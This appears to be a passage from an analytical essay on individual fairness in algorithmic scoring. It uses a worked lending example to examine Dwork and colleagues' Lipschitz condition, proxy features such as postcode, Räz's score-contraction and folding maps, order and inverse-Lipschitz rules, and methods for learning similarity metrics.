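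Both conditions are necessary for equality. If everyone in group a is at distance 3 from everyone in group b, the earthmover distance is 3, but two chances of acceptance cannot differ by more than 1. The triangle inequality fails if, for example, Ana and Carla are 0.9 apart but each is 0.1 from Ben. A score that passes can separate Ana from Carla by at most 0.2. If Ana represents one group and Carla the other, 0.9 is still a correct upper limit, but no score that passes can reach it.

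The theorem considers only acceptance and rejection, but the upper limit also holds when there are more outcomes. Combining the outcomes that are more common in one group into a single outcome, and the rest into another, preserves the total variation distance between the groups. For the treatment distance based on ratios of probabilities, Dwork and colleagues prove only the upper limit and leave the exact size of the largest gap open.

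The postcode example meets both conditions, since no declared distance exceeds 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Moving 80% of group a from postcode 1 to postcode 0, without changing their merit, turns group a's distribution into group b's. Each move covers a distance of 0.3, so the average over the whole group is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. No plan has a smaller average, because a plan's average distance is never smaller than the gap of a passing score, and the lender's own score passes with a gap of 0.24. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.24, and the lender's score has the largest gap that its metric permits.

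Under the reference metric, moving people to the other postcode adds no distance, so the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0. Every score that passes under this metric must therefore give both groups the same average. The choice between the two metrics determines whether the gap between those averages can be as large as 0.24 or must be zero.

Even when the earthmover distance is large, a system can pass without producing a large gap. Scoring people by merit alone also passes under the declared metric and gives both groups an average of 0.65. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises the theorem as stating that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. The "only if" applies to the guarantee, so when the distance is large, some passing systems violate statistical parity, but others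 may satisfy it.

A metric that separates the groups can also make it harder to correct a gap between their average scores. Suppose the lender adds 0.24 to every score in group a to equalise the averages. Two neighbours with equal merit, one from each group, now have scores 0.24 apart, although the declared metric puts them at distance 0. The correction therefore violates the metric, even though the deduction that created the gap complied with it.

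*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment on this kind of conflict, in which a researcher applied a method for equalising group outcomes to Adult, a widely used dataset. Individual fairness was more likely to fall when the distance between the groups came from a difference in averages rather than in spread. The postcode gap is a difference in averages. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring statistical parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition for pairs from different groups, while keeping it within each group.

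### Six discriminatory practices

Dwork and colleagues list six discriminatory practices in an appendix and present their framework as a way to prevent them. Eva examines each practice and finds that the Lipschitz condition's ability to detect it depends on the metric. The table summarises each practice and the metrics under which it passes or fails.

| Practice | What the decision-maker does | Fails under a metric that | Can pass under a metric that |
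|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit discrimination | Checks group membership and gives members worse outcomes | ignores membership and its proxies | gives weight to membership or a proxy |
| Redundant encoding | Replaces that check with a practically equivalent feature | ignores the feature | gives the feature enough weight |
| Redlining | Denies or limits financial services in certain neighbourhoods | ignores the neighbourhood | gives the neighbourhood enough weight |
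| Cutting off business | Drops a segment of customers in which the group is over-represented | puts the segment close to other customers | puts the segment far from other customers |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Selects poorly qualified members of the group to build a bad record | puts rejected, qualified members close to qualified people who do well | puts them far apart |
| Reverse tokenism | Rejects a well-qualified outsider to rebut complaints from the group | puts the outsider close to qualified people who do well | sets the outsider apart from them |

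The test cannot distinguish between the first three practices. Eva explains that the condition depends only on the pattern of scores, not on how the system arrives at them, so it cannot separate a check for group membership from a check for something that almost always accompanies it. Deleting the sensitive field from the records does not help either. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study of Facebook that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. They add that a feature can reveal membership in this way without anyone knowing.

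The postcode example is a mild form of redlining, in which the lender lowers scores instead of refusing all loans. It violates individual fairness under the reference metric but satisfies it under the declared one. Dwork and colleagues write that the metric "can" eliminate redundant encodings and so prevent redlining, which is true as long as whoever sets the metric uses it for that purpose. Under their theorem, the smaller the earthmover distance between a group and everyone else, the more the metric protects that group.

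Eva doubts that this will happen when a group has a higher rate of default or reoffending. Group membership and many features correlated with it will then help predict the outcome. A metric built from predictive features will very likely include these proxies, so members and non-members will count as dissimilar and the condition will not detect the discrimination. Eva prefers a group criterion, base rate tracking, which compares average scores with actual rates of the outcome. It needs no metric and would detect the lender's deduction. If s is each applicant's chance of repaying, the expected repayment rate is 65% in both groups, so the criterion allows no gap between their average scores. Where past discrimination has made the rates differ, Eva suggests it might be fair for a system to report different risks while the people who act on its scores give the disadvantaged group preferential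 treatment.

He considers cutting off business structurally the same as redlining and does not discuss it separately, but an example from Dwork and colleagues shows a difference. In a numerical version of the example, 100 of 1,000 people belong to the protected group. A metric based on something correlated with credit scores places 180 people, 90 of them from the protected group, in a low-credit segment far from everyone else. A vendor could show this segment a "blatantly hostile message" and everyone else an attractive offer. This would drive away 90% of the protected group but only 10% of the rest, and every pair would pass because the vendor treats everyone within the segment alike.

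In the redlining case, a critic can ask the lender to remove postcode from the metric. Here the critic may agree that ability to repay is relevant to loan terms, and even a regulator might choose this metric. The critic objects to how the vendor uses the difference in treatment that the metric permits, since a hostile message does not help anyone with poor credit get a suitable loan.

A self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism both involve treating someone much worse than others with similar qualifications, so a suitable metric detects them. The lender's declared metric still permits some self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose everyone in postcode 0 gets a score equal to their merit. The lender can give a postcode 1 applicant with merit 0.5 a score of 0.8, and another with merit 0.8 a score of 0.5. The two applicants are 0.3 apart and their scores differ by 0.3, so the pair passes. Each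 also passes when compared with anyone in postcode 0, because each score differs from the applicant's merit by only 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender accepts the weaker applicant and rejects the stronger one. The reference metric detects this, since an applicant in postcode 0 with merit 0.8 gets a score of 0.8 rather than 0.5.

As an example of reverse tokenism, suppose an applicant in postcode 0 with merit 0.95 gets a score of 0.2 from the lender, while a neighbour with merit 0.94 gets a score of 0.94. The two applicants are 0.01 apart under both metrics, so these scores fail even the lender's own test. The lender could justify the rejection only with a metric that gives weight to something peculiar to that applicant.

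Base rate tracking can miss both practices, because swapping the scores of a qualified and an unqualified member of the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would detect the realistic cases. He also calls the Lipschitz condition's success here a Pyrrhic victory, because nobody has a general procedure for finding the right metric. That judgement seems too strong for reverse tokenism, because the distances needed to detect it are easier to agree on than those needed to detect redlining. People who disagree about how much postcode should count can still agree that two neighbours with almost the same finances are similar. Dwork and colleagues likewise expect that machine learning can help set distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight.

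### Recorded features and the qualities they stand for

The reference metric in the postcode example assumes that s measures merit correctly, but real records seldom contain the quality that a decision-maker cares about. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* gives the example of a college that wants to admit students with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal. The college cannot observe grit, so it uses scores from a self-report survey. A parole board interested in a prisoner's propensity to commit crime might instead have a record of crime in the prisoner's family.

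Random errors in such measurements make decisions less accurate for everyone, but errors that differ between groups are a more serious problem. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* calls this structural bias and defines it as greater distortion between groups than within them when true qualities are translated into recorded features. For example, it cites research finding that verbal questions on the SAT admissions test function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on their scores as a measure of ability. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a system that predicts reoffending from rearrest records. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the records exaggerate that group's reoffending, and a model trained on them will probably do so too.

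Suppose the lender in the postcode example drops the postcode deduction, but its records understate the merit of everyone in group a by 0.1. True merit still has the same distribution in both groups. Under the critic's metric, |s − s′|, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.1. A lender that scores people by recorded merit satisfies individual fairness under this metric, yet gives group a an average score 0.1 lower than the equally deserving group b. The gap remains without the postcode deduction because recorded merit is itself correlated with group membership.

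*On the (im)possibility of fairness* concludes that a system which is individually fair with respect to biased records will discriminate. Whether to trust the records depends on assumptions about qualities that nobody can observe. Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, distances between recorded features are a sound basis for individual fairness. Under the alternative, "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so large differences in the records reflect bias. Some people accept this assumption as a factual claim, while others adopt it as a policy because they think differences due to circumstances such as the quality of local schools should not affect the decision.

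Either assumption can lead to unfair treatment if it is wrong. If the records are biased, individual fairness based on them favours the group that they make look better. If the groups really do differ in the relevant quality, a system that equalises their outcomes treats the better-qualified group unfairly. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues does not establish which assumption is correct, because someone must first decide whether to calculate the earthmover distance from recorded or true qualities. In the original postcode example, the distance was 0 under the reference metric only because the example stipulated that the groups had equal merit, which a real lender could dispute.

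Binns argues that the real disagreement is therefore between these assumptions, not between individual and group fairness. Someone who trusts the records can express that view with a similarity metric based on them, or with a group measure that allows outcomes to differ as much as the recorded rates do. Binns seems right about the source of the disagreement, but the allowed gap is easier to see in a group measure, where it is explicit. The metric in the postcode example permits a gap of 0.24, which a reader must calculate from the weights and the distribution of the groups.

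### When a group-correlated feature is relevant

One common response is to leave sensitive attributes, such as race and gender, out of the metric. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes similarity in terms of non-sensitive features. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which presents a framework for sequential decisions, excludes sensitive features in its experiments on the grounds that people could otherwise use differences in them to justify unfair decisions. People could use differences in postcode the same way if postcode reveals the sensitive feature nine times out of ten, but a rule that excludes only sensitive features leaves postcode in the metric.

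Pearlman, Slowik and Young report in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI* that Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in August 2024. Under the amendment, an employer violates civil rights if it uses AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, or uses "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The provision applies from January 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Passes New Law to Address AI in the Workplace* (2024). The clause on zip codes covers their use as a proxy, so an employer with another reason to consider where people live might argue that it doesn't apply. The clause on discriminatory effects applies whichever feature the employer used.

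Banning every correlated feature would go too far, because almost any feature is correlated with group membership to some degree. Eva asks "how much correlation is too much?" but gives no answer. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies, reports that practitioners tend to sort features into low, medium and high risk, but that it is unclear which cutoffs would work for all demographic groups. It proposes a single criterion for different types of features and for large and small groups. It also proposes a way of altering a feature to weaken its connection with the group, which would give developers an alternative to dropping the feature or leaving it unchanged.

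A feature can correlate strongly with group membership and still be relevant to the task. Dwork and colleagues give a credit example in which the protected group is heavily over-represented among people with low credit scores, but they say it still seems fair to offer better terms to people who are better able to repay. A metric that ignored credit scores would require the bank to offer nearly the same terms to people who are likely to repay and people who are not. A flood insurer has a similar reason to count postcode, regardless of who lives in the areas at risk.

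A good reason to count a feature does not justify every possible weight. Suppose the lender shows that applicants in postcode 1 have a 0.1 lower probability of repaying than other applicants with the same recorded merit. This would support a weight of 0.1, which permits a gap between the groups of at most 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The declared weight of 0.3 permits a gap of 0.24, so two-thirds of it would lack a justification. The critic could also object to the weight of 0.1, for example because lenders' past refusals to invest in postcode 1 had made its residents poorer. That objection is about who should bear the losses from past discrimination, which repayment data cannot settle.

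Some arguments for counting a group-correlated feature aim to help the disadvantaged group. Dwork and colleagues describe a view of affirmative action on which the original metric misses potential that people could not develop because they had less access to resources. On this view, one should compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group, even if their records differ. Dwork and colleagues suggest looking for a new metric that is as close as possible to the original but keeps the earthmover distance between the groups small.

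In the version of the postcode example with biased records, the lender can add 0.1 to the recorded merit of everyone in group a before calculating distances. This reduces the earthmover distance from 0.1 to 0. Two equally deserving people from different groups are then at distance 0, so the lender must give them the same score. This metric uses group membership directly, so a rule that excluded sensitive attributes and their proxies would forbid it. The adjustment is a correction if the records really understate group a's merit, but a new form of unequal treatment if the lender has merely assumed that they do.

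## How scores can be altered against a group while the metric stays fixed

Even when everyone accepts the metric, someone can change the scores to make one group do worse without violating the Lipschitz condition. The condition only limits how differently two people may be treated, so if the original scores satisfy it and the change never increases the distance between two scores, the new scores satisfy it too.

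Suppose a regulator ends the dispute over postcodes by imposing the critic's metric, |s − s′|, under which only merit counts. The lender then gives each applicant a score equal to their merit, which passes. In a new pool of applicants, the two groups have the same average merit but a different spread:

| Merit | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 50% | none |
| 0.30 | none | 70% |
| 0.40 to 0.50, spread evenly | 30% | 10% |
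| Above 0.50, averaging 0.70 | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.395 |

The top 20% have the same distribution of merit in both groups.

### Maps that never increase distances

Let φ be a function that turns each old score into a new one. Räz calls φ non-expansive if |φ(r) − φ(r′)| ≤ |r − r′| for any two scores r and r′. If the original system M passes, then for every pair of people

|φ(Mx) − φ(My)| ≤ |Mx − My| ≤ d(x, y).

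The first inequality holds because φ is non-expansive, and the second because M passes. The argument works for any metric, so someone can choose φ without knowing d. A map that moves two people's scores further apart may also pass if the distance between those people is greater than the difference between their original scores. This cannot happen under the regulator's metric, because the distances between applicants equal the differences between their original scores.

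The guarantee also survives any further processing of a lottery's outcomes, as Dwork and colleagues proved, but this gives the lender less room to disadvantage a group. Suppose a yes-or-no lottery approves Ana with probability p, and the lender then approves a share u of the lottery's winners and a share v of its losers. Her new chance is v + (u − v)p, a straight-line function of the old one with a slope between −1 and 1. Two groups that had the same average chance before therefore still do. The lender can open a gap between equal averages by changing the scores themselves, because it can then treat some ranges of scores differently from others.

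### Constant scores, translations and reflections

The simplest non-expansive map gives everyone the same score, as when a college rejects every applicant, a case Fleisher calls Universal Rejection. High Risk is a second counterexample to the idea that similar treatment is enough for fairness. In it, a system that scores people's risk of reoffending satisfies the condition, and its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount. This shift, called a translation, might move two people's scores from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.7, which are as far apart as before. Fleisher's general recipe for more cases is to make an arbitrary change that worsens the outcome equally for everyone.

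A defender could reply that these systems are bad or unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that justice is fairness on John Rawls's influential view, and that many accounts of fairness require treatment that one can justify to the people affected. Ben-David and colleagues hold instead that the treatment of a single person can be right or wrong, but is fair or unfair only in comparison with the treatment of others. On that view, someone whose score rose along with everyone else's has a weaker claim of unfairness. Fleisher also argues that, whatever "unfair" means, individual fairness should not take priority over other tests if it permits decisions that are plainly wrong.

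Räz also argues that neither Universal Rejection nor High Risk necessarily discriminates, since discrimination, under the definition he uses, puts members of a socially salient group at a relative disadvantage because of their membership. Rejecting everyone would also do serious harm to a college that has places to fill.

A translation can hurt one group more than another if there is a cut-off. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.4, which is 50% of group a and 30% of group b. It then subtracts 0.1 from all scores but keeps the same cut-off. Only the top 20% of each group still qualify, so the approval rate falls by 30 percentage points for group a and 10 for group b. The approval rates are now equal, so the decisions would do better on a test for statistical parity.

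Räz concedes that this works only in special circumstances. Many members of the group must have scores just above the cut-off, and the lender must control both the scores and the cut-off. If the cut-off also drops by 0.1, the same people get loans as before. The lender could also have raised the cut-off to 0.5 without changing the scores, so the translation gives it no new power over who is approved. It may, however, make the change harder to notice.

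A reflection reverses the scale around a point c, so that φ(x) = 2c − x. Reflecting around 0.5 gives the applicants with merit 0.24 a score of 0.76, and an applicant with merit 0.90 a score of 0.10. All distances stay the same, so the scores pass the fairness test. Ben-David and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the definition's lack of "direction". It can be used to find two similar people whom a system treats differently, but not to determine which of them is worse off. They argue that a meaningful notion of individual fairness should identify the person who is mistreated. In practice, few lenders would reflect their scores, because they would then lend to the applicants least likely to repay.

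The groups have equal average scores, and constant maps, translations and reflections keep them equal because all three are straight-line functions. To make the averages differ, the lender has to treat some range of scores differently from the rest.

### Local contractions

Räz constructs two maps that act on an interval from t to t′. A local contraction moves everyone in the interval to a single point t* within it. A folding map reverses the order of the scores in the interval.

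| Old score x | Local contraction | Folding map |
|---|---|---|
| Below t | x + (t* − t) | x |
| From t to t′ | t* | 2t − x |
| Above t′ | x − (t′ − t*) | x − 2(t′ − t) |

A local contraction collapses an interval of the scale to a single point. The distance between two people shrinks by the length of the part of the interval that lay between them, so no distance increases.

By Proposition 18, contracting the interval to t lowers group a's average score by at least as much as group b's if two conditions hold: group a's density is at least as high as group b's at every score in the interval, and equal shares of the two groups score above t′. If group a's density is higher over some part of the interval, its average falls by more than group b's.

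The proof compares the two losses. A person in the interval with score r loses r − t, and everyone above it loses t′ − t. Equal shares of both groups are above the interval, so those losses cancel, leaving

extra loss of group a = ∫ (r − t)·[f_a(r) − f_b(r)] dr,

where the integral runs from t to t′, and f_a and f_b are the densities of the groups' scores. Neither factor is ever negative.

In the example, the lender contracts the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, which lowers every score within it to 0.4 and every score above it by 0.1. Scores within the interval fall by 0.05 on average. Group a has 30% of its members in the interval and 20% above it, so its average falls by 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.035. Group b has 10% in the interval and 20% above it, so its average falls by 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.025. The averages were both 0.395 and are now 0.360 for group a and 0.370 for group b, so the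 scores no longer satisfy statistical parity.

Most of the loss is common to both groups. To put group a 0.010 behind, the lender lowers group b's average by 0.025, and the strongest applicants in both groups lose the most. The lender can offset some of this loss by adding 0.025 to every score, which returns group b's average to 0.395 and leaves group a's at 0.385. Contracting the interval to 0.5 instead of 0.4 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to each contracted score. Nobody's score then falls, but group b gains 0.075 on average and group a only 0.065.

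A group's average loss equals the length of the interval times the average share of the group that scores above each point in it. For group a, this share falls from 50% at a score of 0.4 to 20% at 0.5, so it averages 35%, and the loss is 0.1 × 35% = 0.035. For group b, it falls from 30% to 20%, which gives a loss of 0.025. A contraction therefore hurts group a more only where a larger share of group a than of group b scores above the points in the interval. If a smaller share of one group scores above every point on the scale, contracting any interval narrows the gap between the groups. The attack is therefore less relevant to a group that is behind throughout, and more relevant to one whose members do well in a particular range. Räz's assumption about the people above the interval matters because both groups would lose 0.035 if 30% of group b, rather than 20%, scored above 0.5.

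Räz gives risk bands as an example of unintended gerrymandering. These would be order-preserving contractions, but ordinary risk bands usually violate the Lipschitz condition. If everyone from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 0.45 and everyone from 0.5 to 0.6 gets 0.55, two people with merit 0.499 and 0.501 get scores 0.1 apart, although their merit differs by only 0.002. A map that satisfies the condition has to bring the scores of neighbouring bands together, and doing this for every band would give everyone the same score.

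The lender could more plausibly create this gap by accident if it capped scores. Suppose it decides that merit above 0.4 makes no difference and records every higher score as 0.4. This map is non-expansive, and it lowers the average to 0.32 for group a and 0.33 for the other group. Group a falls behind by the same 0.010 as before, though the lender may not have meant to favor either group.

### Folding maps

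Folding the same interval leaves a score of 0.40 unchanged, moves 0.45 to 0.35 and 0.50 to 0.30. Everyone above 0.5 loses 0.2. An applicant with merit 0.54 now scores 0.34, lower than an applicant with merit 0.42, who scores 0.38. Räz calls this a version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Dwork and colleagues expected the Lipschitz condition to prevent.

Räz proves in Proposition 23 that a folding map never increases a distance. Two people on the same side of the interval, or both inside it, stay exactly as far apart, because the map shifts or reverses their part of the scale as a whole. The remaining pairs lie on different sides of at least one end of the interval:

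- If one score is ε below t′, inside the interval, and the other is δ above t′, their old distance is ε + δ. The fold places both on the same side of the image of t′, so their new distance is |ε − δ|, which is no larger. The same argument applies at t.
- If one score is ε below t and the other is δ above t′, their old distance is ε + δ + (t′ − t). The new one is |ε + δ − (t′ − t)|, which again is no larger.

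Proposition 24 has the same assumptions as Proposition 18 and the same conclusion for folding, but with twice the gap. A person in the interval with score r loses 2(r − t) instead of r − t, and everyone above the interval loses 2(t′ − t). In the example, the averages therefore fall by 0.07 and 0.05.

The lender can harm group b more by using a wider interval, because at every point from 0.30 to 0.50, a larger share of group a than of group b scores above that point. Between 0.30 and 0.40, the shares are 50% of group a and only 30% of group b.

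| Change to the scores | Average of group a | Average of group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 |
| Contract 0.4–0.5 to 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.370 | 0.010 |
| Fold 0.4–0.5 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
| Contract 0.3–0.5 to 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.340 | 0.030 |
| Fold 0.3–0.5 | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.060 |

The gap of 0.060 is the largest possible under the regulator's metric. To turn group a's distribution of merit into group b's, one can move 50% of the group from 0.24 to 0.30 and 20% of it from the interval, where the average is 0.45, down to 0.30. The average distance moved is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the earthmover distance between the groups is at most 0.06. It is also at least 0.06, because no passing score can have a gap larger than this distance and the fold has a gap of 0.06.

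More generally, when the metric is the difference in merit, folding every range in which group a is ahead always produces the largest permitted gap. If group a is behind everywhere, scoring people by merit produces that gap without any folding.

The optimisation procedure of Dwork and colleagues can find such a map automatically. A vendor whose loss function penalised approving members of group a and rewarded approving members of group b would get scores with a gap of 0.060. The regulator's metric would cap the gap at that figure but would not stop the vendor from seeking the largest gap allowed.

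### Effects on the ranking

Räz also measures how much each map changes the ranking of people within a group, with Kendall's tau distance. This distance counts the pairs whose order differs between two rankings. Completely reversing a ranking of n people changes the order of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

A local contraction reverses no pairs, but it creates ties, so Räz counts tied pairs instead of reversed ones. By Proposition 20, if the interval contains more members of group a than of group b, the contraction ties more pairs in group a. With 30 people from group a and 10 from group b in the interval, it ties 435 pairs in the first group and 45 in the second. Members of group a who had scored higher than others in the interval lose that advantage.

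Proposition 26 is the corresponding result for folding. It shows that the fold reverses more pairs in group a than in group b, but it requires more assumptions. Group a must have more members than group b with scores in the interval, and within each group these scores must be equally spaced. The two groups must have the same distribution of scores in the stretches just above and just below the interval, each as long as the interval. No two members of the same group may have tied scores before or after the fold.

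The fold reverses the order of everyone in the interval, which in the same example gives 435 reversed pairs in group a and 45 in group b. It also drops people who were just above the interval below some who were in it or just beneath it. In the proof, Räz matches each of these additional reversed pairs in group b with a different one in group a, so group a still has more reversed pairs overall. People further away keep their place in the ranking relative to everyone else.

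These counts depend on the groups' sizes as well as their distributions, so they can differ just because one group is larger. Suppose group a has 300 members, group b has 100, and 10% of each have scores in the interval. A contraction still ties 435 pairs in group a and 45 in group b, which is about 1% of all pairs in each group. Räz acknowledges that his measure is absolute and suggests adjusting it for group size.

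Both propositions also ignore pairs made up of one person from each group. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, a paper on medical risk scores, argue that a model can rank people well within every group and still favour one group over another when they compete for the same treatment. They extend the concordance index, which is the probability that a model gives the higher risk score to whichever of two people has the event, such as a heart attack, first. Their version specifies the groups to which the earlier and the later patient belong:

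xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in a, j in b),

where R is the risk score and T the time of the event. They prove that the ordinary index is a weighted average of these figures over all pairs of groups, so a good overall figure can hide a poor one for a particular pair. In two case studies of cardiovascular risk models, the measure detected biases that existing measures overlooked. It could also detect a fold, provided that the original scores ranked people roughly correctly.

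### When altering the scores is worth it

Räz acknowledges that his local maps work only if the groups have different distributions of scores. If the distributions are the same, any φ changes both groups' averages equally, so no one can use these maps against group a while sparing group b. Räz concludes that individual fairness protects all groups well in that case.

Even when the distributions differ, the map affects everyone in the interval, and everyone on at least one side of it, whatever their group. A lender that wants to hurt group a and cares little about group b may accept this, but one that depends on its best customers may not. Local maps still lose less accuracy than reflecting all the scores, because they leave much of the ranking intact.

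Under Räz's definition, a change that equalises the groups can also count as gerrymandering against one of them. If group a averages 0.6 and group b 0.5, giving everyone a score of 0.1 lowers the averages by 0.5 and 0.4. The degree of gerrymandering is 0.1, even though both groups now have the same average. Interpreting the degree therefore requires the averages before and after the change.

### Requiring the order to stay the same

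Räz suggests that in some contexts fairness should preserve the order of scores as well as limit the distances between them. Dwork and colleagues remark that a credit score is easy to read as a measure of quality, but that this reading becomes unclear once a metric combines several attributes. A rule about order therefore also requires deciding who ought to rank above whom.

Ben-David and colleagues describe meritocratic fairness, an existing notion under which a system may not prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Violations have a direction because the more qualified person is always the one mistreated. Fleisher objects that existing oppression affects how merit is distributed, so a rule based on merit is likely to reproduce the biases it should correct.

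An order rule would forbid reflections and folds. Whether it forbids contractions depends on how it treats ties, and a practical repair may need to allow them. In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study systems that shortlist candidates by their estimated chance of being qualified. They show that even if these estimates are correct on average at every score, the system may shortlist someone who is less likely to be qualified than a rejected member of the same group. To prevent this, they require that within each group, people with a higher score be at least as likely to be qualified as people with a lower one.

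Their algorithm merges neighbouring score levels until no violations remain, while keeping as many separate levels as possible. Because it merges only neighbours, nobody overtakes a person who originally had a higher score, although the two may end up level. In simulations with US census data, scores often became only slightly coarser and shortlists only slightly longer. This is a sensible repair for the problem it addresses, but it relies on ties, which a local contraction also creates. A rule that allows these ties does not prevent the lender from contracting the interval from 0.4 to 0.5.

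A stricter rule could forbid new ties. Wang and colleagues' measure is strict in this sense because it doesn't count a tied pair as correctly ranked. But the lender can get around such a rule by shrinking the interval instead of flattening it. If it multiplies every difference within the interval by 0.01 and lowers the scores above the interval by the amount it shrank, all applicants keep their places in the ranking. The resulting gap between the groups' averages is 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 from flattening.

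### Requiring different people to get different treatment

A contraction works because the Lipschitz condition sets a maximum difference in treatment but no minimum. Eva defines an inverse Lipschitz condition that sets one:

D(Mx, My) ≥ d(x, y) for every pair.

Eva calls the combination of two demands, to treat similar people similarly and to treat dissimilar people dissimilarly, the strong Lipschitz condition. It requires the distance between two people's treatments to equal the distance between the people. He thinks the second demand is at least as compelling as the first. For example, he calls it manifestly unfair for a pretrial system to predict similar reoffending rates for men and women when women reoffend much less.

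Both local maps in the lending example violate the inverse condition. The contraction gives the same score to applicants with merit 0.42 and 0.48, who are 0.06 apart. The fold gives applicants with merit 0.45 and 0.55 the same score of 0.35. Squeezing the interval also violates the condition because it reduces distances, even though it creates no ties.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* gives a softer condition for transformations of people's features, under which no distance may change by more than ε in either direction. Applied to scores with an ε of 0.05, it would rule out collapsing the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 into a single point, because that shortens some distances by 0.1. It would still permit collapsing an interval half as long.

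The full inverse condition has serious drawbacks. A clinic that offers every patient the same vaccine violates it whenever the metric puts two patients any distance apart. The condition may be impossible to satisfy with a single score. If Ana, Ben and Carla are all 0.5 apart, no three scores can match those distances, because the two outer numbers on a line are always further apart than either is from the middle one. The vendor also loses the freedom to choose among many systems that pass under one metric, which Dwork and colleagues wanted to preserve.

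The strong condition also makes a bad metric worse. Under the lender's earlier declared metric, which added 0.3 for a different postcode, both the score based on merit alone and the score with the deduction passed. The strong condition would reject the merit score, because it gives the same score to two equally deserving applicants from different postcodes. The lender would then have to score those applicants differently, which the metric previously only permitted. Eva recommends neither condition for individuals, since both need a similarity metric.

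Even the strong condition allows translations and full reflections, because both keep every distance the same. Adding an order rule leaves only translations. A translation cannot create a gap between the groups' averages, but it can still produce High Risk, in which everyone's score is too high by the same amount. Base rate tracking would not detect this either, because the two differences it compares stay the same under translation. To show that the scores are too high, a critic has to compare them with how often people reoffend.

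## How learned metrics disadvantage a group without intent

For many tasks, unlike the examples so far, nobody can write the metric down. An admissions officer may recognise that two applicants are similar without being able to give a formula for the distance between them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to learn a metric from people's judgements. These methods reproduce whatever patterns the judgements contain, so a learned metric can increase the distance between two groups without anyone intending it.

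### The Mahalanobis distance

Many of these methods look for a metric of one particular form, the Mahalanobis distance. If x and y are lists of two people's features, written as numbers, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)],

where K is a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. K has to be positive semi-definite, which means that the expression under the root is never negative. Learning the metric means estimating K.

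With two features, merit s and a postcode p of 0 or 1, the formula becomes

d² = k₁₁(s − s′)² + 2k₁₂(s − s′)(p − p′) + k₂₂(p − p′)².

The table gives the distances for two pairs of applicants under three different matrices.

| k₁₁ | k₁₂ | k₂₂ | Same merit, different postcodes | Merit 0.8 in postcode 1 and merit 0.5 in postcode 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
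| 1 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |

The first matrix counts only merit. The second also counts postcode, with a weight of √0.09 = 0.3. In the third, the negative k₁₂ lets extra merit offset living in postcode 1, so this matrix gives the metric fitted to the score s − 0.3p from the postcode example. An entry like k₁₂ can also help a disadvantaged group. For example, Fleisher's second university needs such an entry to express its SAT adjustment for black applicants.

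### Sets of comparable people

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods, FACE and EXPLORE. FACE starts from sets of people whom an expert considers comparable for the task. Differences within a set should not matter, so FACE finds the directions in feature space along which members of the same set differ most. It gives those directions a weight of 0 and every other direction a weight of 1. EXPLORE uses pairs of people that an expert has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the label "comparable" becomes less likely as distance grows, and finds the K that best fits the labels.

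FACE can separate two groups by accident. Suppose two loan officers compile the sets, each from the files of a branch that serves a single postcode. Every set contains applicants with the same finances but different ages, so FACE correctly removes age from the metric. But no set includes people from both postcodes, so postcode keeps its full weight and two applicants who differ only in postcode are 1 apart. The Lipschitz condition then lets the lender treat them as differently as it likes, although neither officer expressed any view about postcodes.

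Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on FACE's error that combines an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and a bias that remains. More data from the same two branches would not help the lender either, because the sets would still never mix postcodes.

### Human arbiters

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) builds the metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can judge who is similar to whom without having to explain why. Ilvento assumes that there is only one arbiter or that all arbiters agree.

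The arbiter can say relatively easily whether a is closer to b or to c, but finds it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so the method uses few of them. It picks one person as a representative, r, and uses comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. The arbiter then gives the numerical distances from r to the first and last person in the list. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half. For 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.05, it needs roughly 10,000 comparisons for sorting and on the order of 20 numerical distances. Covering every pair would require 499,500 numerical distances.

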